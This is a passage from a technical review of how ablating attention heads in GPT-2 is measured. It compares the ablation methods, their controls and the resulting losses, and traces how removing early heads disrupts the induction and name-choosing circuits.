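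In optimal ablation, gradient descent chooses the constant for one dataset, so the constant may help later layers with that dataset, for example by making names more likely when every answer is a name. This can happen in more ways with an early head because many later components read from it. The measured effect of removing the head is therefore best taken as a lower bound on its importance for the task.

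### Replacing only the attention pattern

The methods so far replace everything the head writes. To test whether it matters where the head attends, one can keep its values and replace its attention weights. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), a study of a model that fills in missing entries of a matrix, forces heads to attend equally to all tokens and calls this uniform ablation. GPT-2's mask allows the $i$-th token to attend to only $i$ tokens, so the equivalent is

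$$h_i^{\text{unif}} = W_O \,\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} W_V\, x_j$$

With uniform attention, L4H11's output would still depend on the text. The head would write an average over all the tokens so far, which retains some information about which words have appeared but not which one came last. The average also keeps the constant part of the value vectors. But the output can be unnatural, because averaging hundreds of value vectors gives a very different result from copying one.

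Any other fixed pattern can replace the uniform one. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) gives the general form as $\widetilde{Z} = PV$, where $V$ holds the values and $P$ is a fixed set of weights that sum to one at each position. Researchers can test a specific account of a head by choosing $P$ to match it. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes giving a previous-token head perfect previous-token attention in a two-layer model without MLPs. This recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the head. A simple pattern for an induction head recovered about 65%, so the account of that head was less complete.

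### Dividing the damage between attention patterns and values

Ordinary ablation lets every later component respond. Olsson and colleagues call this full ablation and compare it with pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs. In the first, they run the intact model and save every head's attention pattern. In the second, they zero the chosen head's output and force all heads to use the saved patterns. A later head then writes

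$$h_i' = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\text{intact}}\, W_V\, x_j'$$

where $x_j'$ is the altered, normalised stream. The head attends to the same tokens as before, but the values it copies may have changed.

If $L$ is the loss, the two experiments together split the damage:

$$L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{intact}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{preserved}} - L_{\text{intact}})}_{\text{through values}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{preserved}})}_{\text{through attention patterns}}$$

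The part labelled "values" also includes the head's direct effect and any MLP changes that reach the output without altering attention. Removing L4H11 should produce a large second term, because induction heads use its output to decide where to attend. A researcher who ran only the pattern-preserving version could conclude that L4H11 hardly matters.

The split between values and attention pattern also depends on which is changed first. Suppose a later head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 4 and 0, so its output is 3.6. Removing an early head changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 and the first value to 3, so the output falls to 1.5. Changing the value first gives 2.7, so the values account for 0.9 of the drop and the pattern for 1.2. Changing the weights first gives 2.0, so the pattern accounts for 1.6 and the values for 0.5.

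The second term can be negative. If later heads compensate by attending to different tokens, freezing their patterns blocks the compensation, and the pattern-preserving loss may be higher. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, report similar results from both methods when measuring how well the predictions of small GPT-2 and Pythia models match human reading times. Their GPT-2 models had only one or two layers, with few or no later attention patterns to preserve, so agreement in those models is not very informative. But the Pythia models had between 6 and 24 layers, so the two methods can also agree in deeper models, at least on this measure.

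### Following a single path

Path patching narrows the question further, to whether one head affects another without going through the heads in between. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that ordinary replacement can't distinguish a direct connection from A to C from a chain that runs through B. Wang and colleagues' procedure for GPT-2 small uses four runs. To test the path from L4H11 to the keys of L5H5, an induction head:

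1. Run the model on the original text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on an altered text and save L4H11's output.
3. Run the original text with L4H11's output from step 2 and all other heads fixed at their values from step 1. Recompute the MLPs and LayerNorm, and save the keys that L5H5 would now have.
4. Run the original text once more with those keys in L5H5, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the output.

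Because the MLPs respond in step 3, a path that counts as direct can still pass through them. This matters a lot for a layer-0 head, since the first MLP reads its output immediately. Wang and colleagues also use the final residual stream as the receiver to measure a head's direct effect on the logits. For an early head, this measurement includes the effects of all the later MLPs on its output, which the direct effect defined earlier excludes.

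*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths. A researcher states which paths matter, removes the contributions of the rest, and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal version in which the researcher specifies the senders, the receivers and the components to freeze. Freezing the MLPs as well would show whether L4H11 affects L5H5 without going through them.

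### Do the methods agree?

Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement matters less for some questions than for others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used zero ablation to study circuits in several model families, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. These studies use larger models and don't single out early heads.

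The methods differ more when researchers use them to find a circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such searches, scored circuits by how far their behaviour departs from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect score. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a search based on counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation, 0.30 for optimal ablation and 0.75 for random circuits. But the benchmark also used counterfactual ablation for scoring, which favours searches that use it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) retested search methods with zero ablation, and several that had been strong under counterfactual ablation did much worse.

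### What a sound experiment should control for

The effect of removing an early head should be compared with the effect of removing other heads from the same layer. A head drawn at random from all of GPT-2 small is in layer 5 or later 58% of the time, and removing it may do less damage simply because fewer components follow it. Huang drew 1,000 sets of random heads from anywhere in the model and 1,000 sets matched to the selected heads by layer. The average effect was 0.029 nats for the first group and 0.051 for the second, compared with 0.412 for the five selected heads. Li and Subramani match their random sets by size and type of component, which wouldn't be enough here because it doesn't control for depth.

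One random set of heads isn't enough either, because a single draw could suggest no effect or a substantial one. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, performance on GSM8K fell by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds for the texts and the replacement vectors guards against similar problems. Huang also chose the important heads on one half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half, because picking the largest of 144 noisy results would otherwise exaggerate the effects.

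Accuracy can hide damage to a model that is nearly always right. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's word lists right, and removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its top prediction. The log-probability of the correct token measures that loss of confidence.

The choice of text also affects the results. Li and Janson found that resample ablation did relatively little damage on prompts that all followed one template, such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", and more on the name task, whose templates vary. With one template, the replacement comes from a sentence with nearly the same words in the same places. This similarity should matter especially for early heads, whose outputs mostly carry information about individual tokens and their neighbours. Counterfactual ablation works well on templates but is hard to apply to natural text, which rarely comes in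 pairs that match token for token. Inserting "not" into a sentence, for example, shifts every later word by one position. Testing a head on both templates and natural text shows whether its apparent importance depends on the format.

LayerNorm needs a separate condition because removing a head also rescales every other component's contribution. Zero ablation can change the scale considerably, which in some cases partly offsets the lost output. Rushing and Nanda held all later components at their intact values and compared the logits with the LayerNorm scale either frozen or free to change. For an early head, a researcher can let the later heads and MLPs respond but, at each LayerNorm step, divide by the scale saved from the intact run. The difference between this result and an ordinary ablation is the part of the effect that depends on rescaling.

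## How much does the model lose when early attention is removed?

Most studies measure the cost of a removal in perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_n$ to the $n$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right)$$

Removing all the attention in layer 0 of GPT-2 severely damages the model, while removing one early head usually raises perplexity by a few percent or has no measurable effect. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so multiplying perplexity by $r$ adds $\ln r$ to the loss. A 10% rise in perplexity adds 0.095 nats to the loss, and a doubling adds 0.69.

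### Removing a whole layer

*First Attentions Last* removed the attention from one layer of a pretrained GPT-2 at a time and left the MLPs in place, which is equivalent to zero-ablating all the layer's heads at once. It measured perplexity on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text), BookCorpus and CC-News. Removing the attention in layer 0 raised perplexity far more than removing it in any later layer, including in the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper plots these results without giving the values. Its appendix is inconsistent about the base model, calling it the 117-million-parameter version but naming the GPT-2 large checkpoint.

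The paper does give numbers for other model families. Removing the first layer's attention raised CodeLLaMA-34B's perplexity on program code from 1.80 to 4.56, while removing a later layer's attention raised it to only 1.81 on average. For LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia text, removing the first layer's attention raised perplexity from 7.39 to 34.37. The paper reports an average of 4.37 when a later layer's attention is removed, well below the intact model's 7.39. Removing a typical attention layer is unlikely to improve a model that much, so this average is probably wrong, and so is the paper's claim that the first layer matters 7.9 times as much as the others.

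In GPT-2, the first attention output also has the largest gradient, so a small change to it would alter the loss more than an equally small change to a later layer's attention output. Measuring the gradient doesn't require a replacement vector, so it avoids the problems of zero ablation. But the residual stream's magnitude usually grows with depth, so a change of fixed size is proportionally larger in early layers, which may explain part of the difference.

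Earlier work had found the same pattern for whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) zero-ablated each layer, including its MLP, in all four sizes of GPT-2 and in four Pythia models. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact models on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic and made their next-token predictions extremely uncertain. Deleting a middle layer did far less harm, and swapping two neighbouring middle layers did even less. Across the experiments, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, though this range evidently excludes deletion of the first layer.

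Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. They suspect that GPT-2 withstands deletions better than Pythia because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity. It notes that researchers had seen the same in ResNets, image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running sum.

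Because these experiments used zero ablation, missing offsets may account for some of the damage. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) instead overwrote the weights of one layer of GPT-2 medium with those of another, so that the layer still wrote something. Garcia then measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, taking the worse of the two directions for each pair. The divergence was 0.036 nats for layers 4 and 5 but 2.60 for layers 0 and 1. Every pair that included layer 0 scored above 2.0, so no other layer can replace layer 0, even approximately.

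The other early layers matter much less than layer 0. When Garcia skipped all of layer 5, which is in the first third of GPT-2 medium, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 19.19 to 20.17, or 5.1%. Skipping layer 15, which is later in the model, raised perplexity by a similar 5.4%.

### Removing a few heads

Balogh removed the four candidate duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small (L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0) together. The test used 100 constructed sentences with a repeated content word and 100 without one. For comparison, Balogh separately removed ten random selections of heads from the same layers, and four induction heads. The table gives the change in perplexity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

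| Ablation | Heads removed | Repeated word | No repeated word | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Four candidates | +14.3% (10.4 to 18.5) | −0.3% (−3.4 to 3.1) | +14.6 |
| Zero | Random, same layers | Unstable across selections (standard deviation 219%) | – | – |
| Zero | Four induction heads | +151.5% | +212.2% | −60.8 |
| Mean | Four candidates | +9.3% (7.2 to 11.4) | +13.0% (10.2 to 16.1) | −3.7 |
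| Mean | Random, same layers | – | – | −0.5 ± 1.7 |
| Mean | Four induction heads | +1.5% (−0.3 to 3.3) | −0.1% | +1.7 |

Zero ablation of the four candidates does damage only in sentences where a word repeats, which suggests that they specialize in repeated words. Mean ablation does damage in both kinds of sentence, and slightly more in those without a repeat, so the two methods lead to incompatible conclusions about what the candidates do.

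Converting the percentages to nats shows where the disagreement comes from. Since zero ablation also removes the mean, its effect splits into two steps:

| Step | Repeated word | No repeated word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the output with its mean | +0.089 | +0.122 | −0.033 |
| Remove the mean too | +0.045 | −0.125 | +0.170 |
| Total (zero ablation) | +0.134 | −0.003 | +0.137 |

The apparent specialisation comes entirely from the second step, removing the mean. The mean carries no signal for repeats, but removing it happened to hurt one set of sentences and help the other. The random heads give another reason not to read much into the zero-ablation result. Their standard deviation between selections is 219%, so a difference of 14.6 points is unremarkable.

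Mean ablation also has a weakness. Balogh averaged the outputs over 50 sentences, and if some of them contained repeated words, the mean includes a diluted signal for repeats. Inserting that mean into a sentence without repeats would give later layers a false signal of repetition, which could explain why that loss is so high and why removing the mean then lowers it. Sentences without a repeated content word can still repeat "the", so duplicate-token heads have something to detect in both sets.

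The mean-ablation result is still the better guide, and it gives little support for specialisation in either direction. The difference of −3.7 points is about 1.9 standard deviations from the average for random heads.

Missing offsets also cause problems after the first layers. Removing four of the induction heads, which are in layers 5 to 11, more than doubled perplexity under zero ablation but hardly changed it under mean ablation.

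### Removing a single head

Removing L0H1 alone hurt the model more than removing any of the other three candidates. Balogh found that mean-ablating it raised perplexity by 3.8% on sentences with a repeated word and by 5.6% on sentences without one. In nats, this is a little over 40% of the increase in loss from removing all four. The larger effect on sentences without repeats fits the earlier evidence that L0H1 writes generic information about the current token at nearly every position.

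Removing L3H0 lowered perplexity by 0.2% and 0.5%, so the model did very slightly better without it. The head's strong preference for repeated words is therefore a poor predictor of how much removing it hurts the model. Balogh suggests that other heads already supply whatever L3H0 provides.

There is less evidence on the other heads of layer 0. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) ablated L0H0 in GPT-2 and found that this clearly worsened the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, whereas ablating L3H5 had a negligible effect. The test used a single prompt, chosen because it was difficult. Huang's high ranking of L0H0 also suggests that the head matters, but that ranking came from zero ablation.

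### Which heads can GPT-2 do without?

Pruning removes many heads at once to make a model smaller or change its behaviour. A pruning method has to identify which heads are dispensable, and one such method selected L0H1.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scored the heads of GPT-2 small using 500 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The score for head $i$ is

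$$\phi_i = H_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the position to which the head attends most, and $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information between that position and the one chosen by another head in the same layer. L0H1 had the lowest score in layer 0, so the method removed it first at every level of pruning.

This score doesn't measure what happens when a head is missing. L0H1 scores low because the position it attends to, probably the current one in most cases, is easy to predict. But a head that always attends to the current token still copies different information for each token, and the score doesn't depend on what the head copies. The second term is also questionable, because adding mutual information raises the score of a head whose attention duplicates that of other heads, although removing such a head should do less harm. The general formula in Bouchaffra's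 paper subtracts this term.

Removing the lowest-scoring head from every layer raised perplexity on GSM8K by 6.0%, from 28.4 to 30.1. At such low pruning levels, removing heads at random sometimes worked better than removing them by score. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that L0H1 is dispensable, and Balogh's direct measurement is stronger evidence that it isn't.

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) zeroed the heads with the smallest query weights across all of GPT-2 small. This mostly removed late heads and spared the early ones in the name-task circuit. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of heads at random in every layer. They measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

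Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched for a set of dispensable heads in GPT-2 XL instead of ranking heads one by one. They froze the model's weights and gave each head a switch that either kept its output or set it to zero. They then trained all the switches together, penalizing each active head and any rise in loss above the intact model's. They trained on passages from WikiText-103 and tested the result on other passages from the same source.

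| Model and text | Heads removed | Intact perplexity | After removing chosen heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, GSM8K | 20% | 28.4 | 33.4 | about 38.0 |
| GPT-2 small, TinyStories | 30% | 11.54 | 23.37 | 140.10 |
| GPT-2 small, TinyStories | 50% | 11.54 | 41.24 | 140.65 |
| GPT-2 small, TinyStories | 70% | 11.54 | 83.79 | 538.39 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiText-103 | 61% (729 of 1,200) | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |

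The TinyStories results suggest that removing early heads does more damage than removing late ones, since random pruning removes heads from layer 0 and the other method mostly doesn't. But the two methods differ in more than depth, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka used one fixed random seed. Balogh's controls show how much a single random selection can mislead under zero ablation. Random pruning also does almost exactly the same damage at 30% and 50%, which would be strange if every head contributed a little. It would make sense if removing a few heads caused most of the damage and the 30% selection already included them.

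In GPT-2 XL, removing one set of 729 heads, well over half the total, improved perplexity, whereas removing 729 heads at random multiplied it by almost 15, averaged over five selections. A random selection of that size has a 39% chance of leaving any particular head in place, but less than a 1% chance of leaving any particular five. A model with only five indispensable heads would therefore nearly always fail under random pruning, even if most of its heads were useless for the task.

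Which heads are dispensable also depends on the text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set of 558 heads. Pruning also reduced the model's ability to reproduce its training data, which perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't measure. The intact GPT-2 XL could continue 5,590 training passages word for word for 16 tokens, but only 315 after the 729 heads were removed. The improvement in perplexity may partly come from fitting the model to Wikipedia's style, since the switches were trained on that text. None of these figures shows how many of the 729 heads were in the early layers.

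### Why the losses don't add up

Let $\Delta L_A$ be the rise in loss from removing head A, $\Delta L_B$ the rise from removing head B, and $\Delta L_{AB}$ the rise from removing both. The interaction between them is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta L_{AB} - \Delta L_A - \Delta L_B$$

The loss from removing both heads, minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone, is zero if the losses add up. It is positive when either head can compensate for the other's removal. Suppose two previous-token heads help a later head choose between the right token and one wrong token, and each raises the right token's attention score by 4 relative to the wrong token's. Suppose also that the model's probability for the correct next word equals the later head's attention to the right token.

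| Heads present | Score difference | Attention to the right token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| One of them | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

Removing either head alone increases the loss by about 0.018 nats, but removing both increases it by 0.693 nats, about 19 times the sum of the individual increases. Testing one head at a time would therefore make each seem dispensable. Redirecting L4H11's attention in the "ninja" prompt may have had a small effect because only that head was changed.

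Layer 0 has the same kind of overlap, so the model can need the layer as a whole without needing most of its individual heads. L0H1 and L0H5 both detect repeats, and L0H6, L0H7 and L0H11 all link tokens that commonly occur together. If one of these heads is removed, another can supply much of the same information to the layer-0 MLP. If all twelve heads are removed, that MLP receives only the current token and its position, and layer 1 starts from a residual stream that contains no information about the context.

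The interaction can also be negative. If head A is useful only because it provides input to head B, and B is useless without that input, removing either head reduces performance as much as removing both. Adding the two separate reductions would count the same damage twice. Early heads often provide input to later ones, so a sum over heads in different layers may overstate the total damage in some places and understate it in others.

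Garcia's experiments on GPT-2 medium removed layers instead of heads. Skipping layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If these effects were independent, they would compound to a rise of 18.0%, but skipping all three layers together raised perplexity by 22.3%. In nats, the joint increase in loss is 0.201, compared with 0.165 for the sum of the individual increases. Garcia suggests that each removal disturbs the input to later layers, which makes the next removal more damaging.

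The effect of removing a group of heads can be much further from the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2 large, Wang used mean ablation to remove the five heads that behaved most like induction heads, none of them early. This destroyed only 3.6% of the model's gain from repeated text. Removing a community of 184 closely linked heads destroyed all of the gain, but also added 4.8 nats to the loss on natural text, which multiplies perplexity by more than 100. Removing comparable random groups destroyed between 20% and 24% of the gain, so group size explains some but not most of the effect.

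Because of these interactions, ranking heads by single removals can't show which set is safe to remove. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) mean-ablated different combinations of ten heads from the name-task circuit of GPT-2 small. It split each head's contribution into a unique part, a part that other heads duplicate, and a part that appears only when heads work together. Two heads with the same single-removal loss can differ in all three parts.

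## How does losing an early head break a later circuit?

A rise in loss doesn't show which later components failed or why. Researchers have traced the failure most closely in two circuits of GPT-2 small: the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and the circuit that picks the right one of two names. In both, an early head writes information that a later head needs in order to attend to the right token. Without that information, the later head still runs but copies from the wrong token.

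### The induction circuit

GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". After an "N" on its own, the model gives some probability to several common endings, such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it is much more confident in "athan". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* uses this example to explain the general pattern A B … A, where the model should predict B. The simplest circuit that can do this has two heads:

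1. At "athan", a previous-token head attends to "N" and writes the identity of "N" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its key at "athan" contains the earlier head's record of "N", so the query and key match.
3. The induction head attends to "athan", copies it and raises its logit.

Let the first A be at position $j-1$, B at position $j$ and the second A at position $i$. Leaving out LayerNorm, the induction head's attention score for B is

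$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\left( x_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1} \right)$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the induction head's query and key matrices, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ combines the previous-token head's value and output matrices, and $r_j$ is everything else in the stream at $j$. The second term is the K-composition between the two heads, and it is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Removing the previous-token head removes this term. The stream at $j$ still contains "athan", so the induction head could copy it, but the key at $j$ no longer marks "athan" as the token that followed "N".

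Suppose there are 100 earlier tokens, and all have a score of 0 except "athan", whose K-composition term is 7. Suppose also that the induction head raises each token's logit by 6 times its attention to that token.

| Previous-token head | Score of "athan" | Attention to "athan" | Added to the logit of "athan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 7 | 92% | 5.5 |
| Missing | 0 | 1% | 0.06 |

The loss of 5.4 cuts the odds of "athan" against an unchanged rival by a factor of about 230. When real induction heads find no match, they often attend to the start of the text instead of spreading their attention evenly, but "athan" loses its boost either way.

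Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit. Such heads appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to record the previous token. An induction head that can't find its match should be about as useless as a missing one. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained their own GPT-2 small and medium models and found that removing the induction heads eliminated the models' tendency to recall a list in its original order. Removing a previous-token head should have a similar effect, but only if the induction heads have no other source for the same information.

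### How complete is the two-head account?

Causal scrubbing can test such an account. A researcher states which paths through the model matter, then runs those paths on the real text and all the others on an unrelated text. If the account is complete, the loss should stay the same.

One such test used a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. The researchers first fed unrelated text to only its two induction heads. On tokens after which induction tends to help, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 nats, so the induction heads normally lower the loss by 0.053 nats. Each account's score is the share of this reduction that it restores. In the two-head account, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and their keys only on the previous-token head. The table shows the scores of this and several broader accounts, first for queries, keys and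 values separately and then for all three together.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding layer-0 heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adding the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adding the full output of the previous-token head and three self-matching heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
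| As in the third row, with queries built as if self-matching heads always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The main figure for the broader account is 89%, between the values in the last two rows. The self-matching heads are layer-0 heads that attend to the current token and any earlier copies of it, much like L0H1 in GPT-2 small.

The low score for queries matters most for ablation because it suggests that layer-0 heads also shape what the induction head matches at the second "N". Losing one of them could therefore disrupt induction even though that head has nothing to do with the previous token. Matching on three tokens also makes induction more robust, because the induction head can find the right place in a long repeat even if one match is weak.

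*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* applied a stricter measure to a two-layer model of the same design. It counts any change in a token's loss as unexplained, so increases on some tokens can't cancel decreases on others. By this measure, the two-head account explained 28.2% and the broadest account 73.5%. One of the induction heads also raised the probability of earlier tokens that are likely to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched. Weaker induction sometimes improved predictions. For example, in an article that mentioned the Newport Folk Festival, the intact model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the actual word was "Jazz".

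These percentages don't carry over directly to GPT-2 small, which has MLPs and nine times as many heads. Wang and colleagues found no head with a significant effect on the queries of the model's induction heads in the name task. But they tested one head at a time, so they could have missed an effect that several layer-0 heads share.

### The circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that the logit of the right name, here "Mary", was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Their circuit has 26 heads. The main ones are:

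| Class | Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0, L0H10 | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came before |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9, L5H8, L5H9 | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
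| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the last clause, here "John". L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have less distinct attention patterns than the other heads in their classes. The induction heads attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Unusually, the later heads use their output to locate the first "John" rather than to predict "went".

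The account implies a chain of failures when L2H2 and L4H11 are missing. The residual stream at "went" no longer contains a record of "John", so the induction heads' keys there don't match their queries, and the heads fail to attend to "went". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads still attend to the second "John", but the values they copy from there lack part of the position signal. Their output therefore no longer steers the name movers' queries away from the first "John". The name movers then divide their attention between "Mary" and "John" and copy both, which shrinks the difference between the two names' logits.

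Wang and colleagues measured the change in attention at the end of this chain, where the name movers normally give "Mary" an average attention of 0.59. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with the contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names, attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". For the heads earlier in the chain, the main evidence is the effect on the logit difference.

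### How much each signal is worth

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: the position of the first "John" and the identity of the token "John". To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from edited sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The table gives the resulting logit difference, which is negative when the model prefers "John".

| Identity signal | Position signal correct | Position signal points to "Mary" |
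|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the wrong one. $T$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong name. Position has more than twice the weight of identity in the formula. Removing early heads deletes the position signal instead of reversing it. The experiment didn't test deletion, but setting $P$ to 0 in the formula gives a logit difference of about 1.

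### What happens when the early heads are removed

Wang and colleagues also removed heads from the isolated circuit. They had isolated it by replacing everything except the MLPs and the 26 heads' roles with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names.

| Heads removed from the isolated circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| L2H2 | 2.28 |
| L4H11 | 1.75 |
| L2H2 and L4H11 | 1.31 |
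| L0H10 and L3H0 | 1.90 |
| L0H1 and L3H0 | 1.66 |
| L0H1 and L0H10 | 1.05 |
| All three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| All four induction heads | 0.97 |
| All four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

The starting value of 3.10 comes from the paper's main results, but its table of removals implies 2.62, so the size of each drop is approximate. The ranking is the same with either value. Losing L4H11 reduces the preference for the right name more than losing L2H2 does, and losing both previous-token heads reduces it by at least half.

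L3H0 contributes less than the layer-0 heads. With L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 all removed, the logit difference is 0.60. Keeping L3H0 raises it to 1.05, while keeping L0H1 instead raises it to 1.90. This agrees with Balogh's finding that removing L3H0 barely affects perplexity.

The duplicate-token and induction heads both supply the position of the first "John", but neither class makes up for the loss of the other in this circuit. Removing either one eliminates more than 60% of the logit difference, whichever starting value is correct. This may be partly because a softmax divides the name movers' attention between names, so a weaker signal can shift that attention by a large amount.

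Removing heads from an isolated circuit can overstate the damage, because the rest of the model might contain substitutes. To check this, Wang and colleagues also removed each class of heads from the full model, and the logit difference was close to that of the circuit with the same class removed. But when they searched for the sets of heads with the largest gaps, they found logit differences up to 3.09 apart after removing the same heads from the full model and the circuit. All four sets that the paper lists include L2H2, L4H11 or both, often with heads from several other classes. The 26-head circuit therefore doesn't fully explain how the model behaves when these early heads are removed.

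If the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors even with no heads removed. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" 23% of the time. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

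An automatic search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) found nine heads that were sufficient for the task. All nine are from the 26-head circuit, and they include previous-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. Being in the larger circuit therefore doesn't show that a head is necessary for the task.

### Potential routes in the weights

Wang's communication map covers every pair of components without choosing a task in advance, so it can point to alternative routes. Its score for K-composition between an earlier head and a later one, called the coupling coefficient, is

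$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

$W_{QK}$ belongs to the later head and $W_{OV}$ to the earlier one, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score $C$ is 0 if the later head's keys can't read anything the earlier head writes. If each head used only one direction, $C$ would be the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. At an angle of 60°, $C$ would be 0.5 and $C^2$ would be 0.25. The average $C^2$ for randomly oriented heads in GPT-2 small is 1/768, so this pair's $C^2$ would be 192 times the chance level.

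In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs have a K-composition score well above chance and 34% have one well below it. A score above chance is therefore too common to identify a circuit. Wang instead selected pairs whose scores stood out from those of other pairs the same number of layers apart, and grouped the heads into communities with a standard clustering algorithm. One community of 30 heads contains L4H11, the five strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers.

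### Losing L4H11 with and without its substitutes

To test this community, Wang gave the full model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small's loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy. The difference, 12.40 nats, is how much the model gains from copying. Wang then mean-ablated different parts of the community and compared each result with the effect of ablating random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

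| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Copying gain destroyed | Median for random sets | Rise in loss on natural text (nats) |
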